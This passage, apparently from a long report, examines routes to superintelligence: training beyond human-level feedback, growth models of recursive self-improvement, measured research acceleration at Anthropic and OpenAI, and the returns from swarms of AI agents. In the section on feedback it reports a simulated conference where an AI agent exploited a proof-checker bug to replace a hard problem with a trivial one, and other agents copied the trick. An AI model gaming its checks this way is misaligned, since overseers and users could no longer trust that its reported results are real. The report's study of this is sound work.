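The results are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier, because people had stated the problems in human terms and a solution can be new without containing a new basic concept. It would be better evidence if an AI system introduced an idea as useful as the group, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century partly to understand why some equations have no general formula for their solutions. Even then, Lerchner could reply that mathematics does not require anyone to extract concepts from the physical world.

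### Feedback above the human level

Training requires a way to tell good work from bad, which becomes harder once a system does better work than its judges. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with automatic checking works only for tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. The paper proposes learning reasoning from demonstrations instead, but part of the imitation problem returns if people supply them.

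People can often judge work they could not have produced. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer takes seconds. A reader can recognise the better of two novels without being able to write either. Human feedback can therefore take a system some way past human ability. This fails when the judge cannot tell a bad answer from an excellent one, and training may then favour the most convincing answer.

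A checker's small error rate also matters more as problems get harder, because right answers become rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, then out of 100,000 attempts the checker accepts 100 right answers and 4,995 wrong ones. About 2% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them would mostly reinforce mistakes.

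AI systems can also find faults that nobody anticipated. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

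Genewein and colleagues suggest making AI systems compete directly, or having some systems set problems for others. Competition gives a result at any level of ability, as it did for AlphaZero. But a system can win a debate and still be wrong, and the problems systems set may have little to do with the ones people want solved. Another option is to reward progress on open scientific questions, where success is harder to fake but may come years apart.

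Mathematics is the easiest case for this kind of training. A proof checker can verify every step of an argument that no person could have found, if the checker works and someone has stated the theorem correctly. The 2026 proofs therefore show that a system with good feedback doesn't always need human examples. They don't show how to train a superhuman doctor or diplomat, whose best decisions might look no better than ordinary ones for years.

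## AI systems doing AI research

AI research suits this kind of training better than medicine or diplomacy does, because many of its results are numbers. An engineer who changes a training algorithm can learn within hours or weeks whether the model's error fell. Once AI systems are good at such work, they can help build their successors, which can then do more of it. This recursive self-improvement could take machines from human level to superintelligence well before anyone emulates a brain, whether the systems improve today's methods or find new ones.

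### From Good's argument to growth models

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

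This argument is strong for one step, since a designer better than any person could presumably build something that people could not. But an intelligence explosion takes many steps, so diminishing returns could stop it, as Chalmers acknowledged. In 2013 Yudkowsky named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra design ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

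*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the idea through more than two dozen publications. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the world economy's doubling time might fall from about 15 years to between a week and a month. In 2019 Philippe Aghion and two other economists distinguished growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite from growth that would reach infinity on a definite date.

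In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, and the quantity would reach infinity in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with first applying this kind of growth to self-improving AI, in 1985. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so they expect various frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before then, but nobody knows where it would bend for AI research.

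Writers also disagree about how much feedback counts as "recursive self-improvement". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI steadily raises the productivity of AI companies. The prosaic version has already begun, but writers still dispute how strong the feedback is and how strong it will become.

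### Doubling times and the number r

Most of this literature starts from a growth model in which research raises software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Automating the research creates a feedback loop, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research input.

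The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research input so far doubles. If doubling the input makes software four times as efficient, r is 2. If researchers have to quadruple the input to double efficiency, r is 0.5. In symbols,

growth rate of S = k × R / S^(1/r)

where S is software efficiency, R is research input per year and k is a constant. Dividing by S^(1/r) makes later gains harder. With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. With full automation on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives:

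| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling times shrink so fast that any number of doublings takes less than 41 months in total. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

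Economists estimate r from past growth in algorithmic efficiency and research input. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year. If research input doubled 1.3 times a year over the same period, r is 1.6 divided by 1.3, or about 1.2. The number of researchers and their computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

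Current AI systems do only part of the research, so doubling their efficiency does not double research input. If doubling efficiency produces f doublings of research input, the loop speeds itself up only if r × f is greater than 1. If AI systems did all the research and developers used the added efficiency to run more copies of the same researcher, f would equal 1. It could be higher if developers instead ran cleverer researchers, and these were worth more than a larger number of ordinary ones.

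Even feedback below the threshold makes long-run progress 1/(1 − r × f) times as fast as it would be with growth in staff and chips alone. Progress is 1.25 times as fast when r × f is 0.2, and twice as fast when it is 0.5.

### Compute for experiments

An AI system that does research needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. If thinking and writing code take half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, an infinitely fast researcher would only halve the total time.

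In the growth model, a shortage of chips for experiments lowers f. Suppose labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles research input but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2. That is half a doubling, so f is 0.5 and the loop accelerates only if r exceeds 2. If r is 1.2, r × f is 0.6 and the loop slows down.

Better software makes many experiments cheaper, and a good researcher can pick more informative tests, stop bad runs early and catch bugs before they waste a week of computing. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and testing at full scale becomes more expensive as the largest models grow.

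Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists modelled these effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of them summarise the paper in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems. They say the most uncertain link in the loop is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, which is roughly what f measures. An acceleration could stall for lack of data, chips or experiments, or because AI improves at skills that do little for research. They do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the model's parameters "very loose" and only a first draft.

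OpenAI has some evidence about how much compute matters. In a survey of 101 of its research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. The lower figure for compute suggests that they valued it more than headcount, although the trade was hypothetical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Use of coding agents and the supply of compute had both increased, so it is unclear which was responsible.

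### Measurements at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam writes that AI models collaborated on or led over 90% of the research tasks in the chart, but he found none that they completed autonomously.

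One reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Another is that an AI system's share of the work can be very different from its share of the progress. A system could lead a quarter of the tasks while people made the few decisions that determined whether the next model was any good.

The effect on the pace of progress is more informative, and Anthropic's public and private accounts of it differed. In August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main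 indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

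METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a guide to going faster. He also said that many of METR's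 conclusions match his own.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in the rate. Including the newest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The index is also skewed towards tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

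Faster progress alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because a good idea from a person can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of thought. METR's attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes is therefore the most valuable part of its assessment, but also the most uncertain.

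Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR gives these informal polls little weight. In May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

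Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, it could still mean that the work overall goes only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Making the same 55% a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.0 to 2.2, while extending the twelvefold speed-up to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.7. The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more at this point than how fast it does them.

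### Measurements at OpenAI

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that between March and October, the rate at which coding agents completed tasks without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

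Averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Research task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could raise the average a lot even if the agents didn't improve. If half of the tasks are monitoring runs and half are writing code to serve models, the rates in the table give an average of 52%. If researchers switch to 80% monitoring, the average rises to 68%.

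OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. So far, then, the agents mostly implement and tune people's ideas, which speeds up scaling more than it replaces it.

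Agent labour has grown much faster than its visible results. In October, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster. Much of October's work will show up only in later models, but an elevenfold increase in agent time does not mean an elevenfold increase in research.

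### Naam against Christiano

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the model above, this would put r × f at about 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would speed up progress by only 11% to 25% in the long run. He expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but with diminishing returns, and thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

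Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's September data. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they completed research tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, and they did no better in July than in the preceding months. Using Epoch's rule of thumb for converting its index into task lengths, he calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed four-hour tasks, 16 times as long, at that success rate. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, had forecast 11 hours for July 2026. Naam acknowledges that research tasks differ from benchmark tasks, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

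Errors compound here as they did in the twenty-step project. An agent that succeeded at each 15-minute step 86% of the time, and never corrected a mistake, would complete eight hours of work less than 1% of the time. Agents do better than this because they can notice and correct some of their mistakes. In October OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

Paul Christiano reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He co-invented the technique of training language models on human preferences, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in November 2026, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. The result might be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything.

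In a podcast interview recounted by Mowshowitz, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and said that ten years of AI progress might fit into one. The forecast is striking partly because he was known for expecting a gradual transition. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

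Christiano had changed his mind about the speed because of how well AI systems had been doing on research problems in mathematics and computer science in the preceding months, and because METR had found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. He emphasises that METR's finding measures the net effect, so it already includes diminishing returns and shortages of compute, and a sceptic cannot subtract them again.

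Naam and Christiano disagree partly because Naam looks at how much AI can do alone, while Christiano looks at how fast people and AI progress together. A team can speed up a great deal even if its AI systems rarely finish a task unaided, so Christiano's measure better shows how strong the feedback is now. If feedback alone had doubled the pace of progress and this were its long-run effect, r × f would be 0.5, and the loop would need to become only twice as strong to sustain itself. OpenAI's rising success rates since March also weaken Naam's impression that research ability had stayed flat.

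They also make different assumptions about what happens next. A doubled pace could come from a one-off increase in research input, as everyone adopts the same good tools. The pace would then fall back as further improvements became harder. It could also be an early stage of a loop in which each improvement brings a larger one. The two cases would look much the same after one year. If the pace has already doubled, it would have to double again about every three months to fit ten years of progress into the next year. At Anthropic, the last doubling took around a year.

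Another disagreement concerns research judgement. Naam expects superhuman ability in fields where machines can check the answers, but doubts that it will carry over to choosing research directions, where an experiment may take months and still give ambiguous results. Christiano treats AI's success in mathematics as a sign of similar progress to come in AI research. The experience of OpenAI's pretraining team slightly supports his view, though the evidence comes from a handful of interviews.

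METR saw no evidence that any bottleneck, including compute for experiments, would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident, because its assessment changed several times as it received more information. On present evidence, Naam's estimate of the feedback looks too low, while Christiano's fastest scenario, which he considers less likely than not, requires a much steeper acceleration than anyone has measured.

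### Surveys on the step to superintelligence

AI researchers have been asked in several surveys how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, in the survey that also covered brain emulation, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then estimated the chance that machine intelligence would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty.

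AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016 and 2022, but started from machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave the chance that machine intelligence would afterwards become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were:

| Survey | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 10% | 75% |
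| Müller and Bostrom, the hundred most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

The AI Impacts survey started from a much higher level of ability than Müller and Bostrom's, which should have made the remaining step shorter, but its respondents were no more confident. They may have noticed that "all professions" is a harder target than "most". But AI Impacts also counted machines that were vastly cheaper than people as vastly better, so a machine could meet the target without being more intelligent than its predecessor. The answers may reflect the wording of the questions as much as respondents' expectations about superintelligence.

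The 2022 survey also asked whether the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research and development. Of those who answered, 54% gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. They answered before any company had published measurements of how much of its research AI was doing.

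## Many AI systems working together

Growth models of AI research assume that more AI researchers produce more research. How much more they produce also affects whether a large enough group of AI systems could be a collective superintelligence, which would outperform every human organisation even if no member were cleverer than a person.

### How a group could outdo a firm

Some work is easy to divide. To search a million lines of code for security flaws, a developer can give each of a thousand agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) a thousand lines to read. A thousand programmers could divide the work the same way, but each would work about 40 hours a week, while the agents could work all 168.

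Specialisation helps with work that doesn't split into identical pieces. One agent can plan, another can write code and a third can look for mistakes. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) examined 193 attempts by single agents at long computer tasks. Checking was closely related to success, but it made up at most 14% of what the agents wrote, and they mostly left it until the end. A separate agent could spend all its time checking.

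Groups of people lose a lot of time to communication. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Firms cope by adding layers of managers, who each pass on only part of what they hear. AI agents can read a long report in seconds and search a shared archive of everything the others have tried. But if a thousand agents each wrote a thousand words an hour, an agent with a working memory of a million words would fill it in the first hour if it tried to read everything. Large groups of agents would still need summaries, and probably something like managers.

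### Copies, mixed teams and markets

The simplest group consists of copies of one model, which differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far and random choices as they write. Copies are easy to create, but they tend to make the same mistakes. A mixed team combines different models, such as an expensive one that plans and cheaper ones that carry out the plan. Its members are less likely to make the same mistake.

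In a market, agents with different owners and goals trade with one another. An agent that handles a firm's contracts might pay one agent to translate a document and another for a legal opinion on it. Nobody has to direct the market, because high prices attract agents to work that is in short supply.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that human-level AI may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. The agents might form a fully automated company or trade in a market, and narrow specialists may be cheaper than a single general system for some jobs. The argument is about how AI might reach human level, and a superintelligent patchwork would have to be far more capable than that.

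Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with one. A company of AI agents could hold such a conversation, since one agent could search the company's records in seconds and answer on its behalf. A market would be less likely to meet the definition. It has no goals of its own and no member who could speak for it, so it is doubtful whether it counts as an intellect.

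### The social view of superintelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think that the growth of intelligence will be social. They write that the explosion "is already here", partly in the "society of thought" inside every reasoning model. By this they mean that a model working on a hard problem produces something like a debate, with one line of thought raising an objection and another answering it. They also see the explosion in teams of people and AI systems, and in groups of agents that have begun to divide and collaborate on a large scale.

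Krier (2025), who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a more practical case. He argues that any single model has limited memory and can do only a limited amount of thinking, and that most innovations have come from many people cooperating and competing. He adds that smarter agents still help.

History supports part of this, since people's shared knowledge has grown far more than their brains have. The debates inside reasoning models are weaker evidence. One network produces both sides and developers train it as a unit, so one could equally call it a single mind that argues with itself. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objects that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Investors who talk one another into a financial bubble are an example.

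Hutter, who proposed AIXI, pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that people are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster. By the same reasoning, a million dogs with perfect communication would not prove a theorem. Hutter still expected superintelligences to form a society. He thought evolutionary pressure would make its members more and more intelligent until they resembled AIXI, so the members of a social superintelligence might not stay ordinary for long.

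### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed about 63% of the time, and at least one of three hundred about 95% of the time. When p is zero, as it is for the dogs, even a billion attempts will all fail.

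Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. If nobody can tell which of a hundred answers is right, picking one at random still gives a 1% chance of success.

Attempts by copies of one model are usually not independent, because a problem that defeats one copy is likely to defeat the next. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts overall. It may have a small chance on every problem, or a good chance on a few and none on the rest:

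| Where the 1% comes from | Solved with 1 attempt | With 100 attempts | With 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance on every problem | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| A 10% chance on one problem in ten | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| A 50% chance on one problem in fifty | 1% | 2% | 2% |

These cases look the same in a test that allows one attempt per problem. In the last two, adding a different model may help much more than adding copies, as long as the different model can sometimes solve problems that the first model never solves.

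Correlated errors also weaken a panel of reviewers. If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, then averaging the scores of n reviewers is only as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred reviewers are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, tried to get different opinions. It showed one reviewing agent everything the coding agent had written, another only the finished output and a third only the whole codebase. None of them caught every error, but the combination was more reliable.

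### Experiments with teams of agents

Teams often look better than single agents because they use more computation. In an internal test at Anthropic, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance.

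Researchers at Stanford removed this advantage by giving both sides the same amount of computation. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The single agent nearly always did at least as well. The researchers think this is because each handover between agents can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text, and weaker models gained more from teamwork.

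Teams have a clearer advantage when agents can work on parts of a job separately. In the route-planning experiments of *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team's plan met the required standard in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 32 for a single agent and 31 for the best of three separate agents. When the task covered two floors, the team succeeded in 19 runs, the single agent in 9 and the best of six separate agents in 16. Repeated attempts therefore gave most of the benefit of teamwork on the larger task.

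Larger groups do not always perform better. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups made of copies of one model. Groups of small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) only got worse as copies were added. Groups of models about ten times larger improved at first and then declined, sharply on reasoning tasks and less on tasks that mainly require knowledge. *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (2025) found that groups of six and ten generally did better than groups of three, but barely better in mathematics.

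Larger groups of AI agents can perform worse because their members disagree. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes a game used by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

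The broadest of these experiments, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Errors spread further in teams without a central agent to check the work.

Newer models show a similar pattern with larger groups. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 found that most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. In two hours, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

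A small group of AI systems can still beat people at a suitable task. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and asked them to find ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the copies scored 0.97 after five days, where 1 means the stronger model reached its full ability. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after seven days. But the copies' best method made no significant difference to one of Anthropic's commercial models. The comparison with people also doesn't show how much nine copies added over one.

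### Naam's case against very large swarms

In October 2026 Naam argued that large groups of agents mostly buy speed. They can get through many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He distinguishes several patterns of returns:

| Pattern | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|
| Linear | Twice as many agents produce twice the output |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Doubling output takes 4 times as many agents |
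| Power law, exponent 0.2 | Doubling output takes 32 times as many |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | Doubling output takes 1,024 times as many |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points |
| Sub-logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last |

Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams fits the last two rows. For example, if the first tenfold increase in agents adds 20 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, a hundred agents gain 30 points and a billion gain just under 40.

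Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from adding researchers. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Yet Naam reports that at OpenAI, the number of tokens used per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. A power law through those two figures would have an exponent of about 0.1. This comparison tends to understate the gains from more AI labour, because agents use tokens for much besides starting experiments, and experiments also need chips.

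Naam's extrapolation is less well supported than his main point. Going from a hundred agents to a billion extends the curve by a factor of ten million. Test scores also can't exceed 100%, so gains near the top have to shrink even if the group keeps improving. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it halves the number of failures. Naam wishes there were more data and expects to revise his view.

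Economists write the speed-up from n workers as n^λ, where λ is 1 if workers never get in each other's way. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with estimates for human teams. A hundred agents would then finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent, but would do 4 to 10 times as much total work to finish it.

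Diminishing returns of this size would not prevent a collective superintelligence, because human organisations have them too. If each agent is as good as one expert, and agents get in one another's way as much as people do, a group needs 10^(1/λ) times as many members to work ten times as fast as the twenty thousand experts in DeepMind's definition. It would need about 540,000 agents if λ is 0.7, or two million if λ is 0.5. If each agent also works ten times as fast as a person, twenty thousand are enough. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing at its recent rate for another decade, then for every copy of an agent developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people.

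This calculation covers work that the experts could eventually finish. Naam's argument is strongest where they would fail because they lacked an idea, since a faster group of similar minds might just fail sooner. OpenAI's best-known example of many agents working together is the Navier–Stokes proof. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that he would not give the use of many agents even 10% of the credit for the proof, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well as the 10,000 that OpenAI used. OpenAI had not compared the two because such runs are so expensive.

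Research fields have the same trouble using more people. Biologists could not have developed gene editing before working out the structure of DNA, however many of them there were. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts need to account for how quickly technology improves our ability to use large amounts of research effort at once. Without such improvements, most of a billion AI researchers might spend their time repeating each other's work or waiting for results.

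### Whether better organisation changes the curve

Some of the decline in large groups comes from bad organisation. Cursor asked its agents to rebuild the database program SQLite in another programming language, using only the manual. Its older swarm got stuck on conflicting edits. In the newer one, planning agents divided up the work and cheaper agents did it, while a neutral agent settled conflicts. The agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and each agent started with a short guide to what others had learned. The Decoder reports that every configuration of the new swarm passed the whole test suite.

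Cursor, which sells this kind of system, ran the test itself. SQLite's source code is also available online and may have been in the models' training data, so the result is better evidence about how well the models coordinate than about how well they invent.

*AutoSwarm* (2026) reports smaller gains on long command-line tasks. Giving agents clear responsibilities and a shared record of the work raised completion rates by 10, 12.5 and 15 percentage points for three models, though with only two runs each.

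Training agents to work together may matter more than assigning them roles. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate instructions to make agents cooperate. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. Brown says that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Experiments with those models probably underestimate what groups of agents can do.

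Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley have found the most direct evidence against Naam. Teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and only a team could finish one task. The advantage was largest on long tasks where agents could check their progress, as they often can in AI research. It is unclear whether this advantage holds beyond a few examples.

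A better test would take problems that a single agent never solves and give them to groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents running the same model, first with the same total computation for each group and then with the same time limit. If success kept rising with group size in both cases, groups would be adding ability as well as speed. Existing experiments suggest that groups can work much faster than a single agent and solve modestly harder problems. That is enough to make a collective superintelligence plausible once the individual agents match human experts.

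### A separate path or a form of scaling

Adding copies of a known model to a known arrangement is scaling in the strict sense. Like letting one model reason for longer, it uses extra computation after training to get better results. Developers were already training agents to cooperate in 2026, so doing more of that also counts as scaling today's methods.

A new way of organising agents may count as a new method. Cursor's older swarm, for example, would probably have stopped improving as it grew, because more agents would have made more conflicting edits.

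Markets fit the idea of scaling less well. No single developer decides to enlarge a market, and a market can gain abilities because new kinds of specialists join.

People might also remain in the group. Suppose a million agents and fifty scientists together met the standard for superintelligence. If the agents would still meet it without the scientists, the first superintelligence would be a machine. Otherwise, it would be a partnership between people and machines.

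## Scientific ability compared with people

Whether a million research agents could manage without their fifty human colleagues depends on which parts of scientific work machines can do. Scientists choose a question, form a hypothesis, prove or test it, and persuade others to accept the result. By late 2026 AI systems could prove some mathematical statements that no mathematician had been able to prove. Their record is weaker on the other parts, and in sciences where testing an idea takes months.

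### The Riemann Hypothesis

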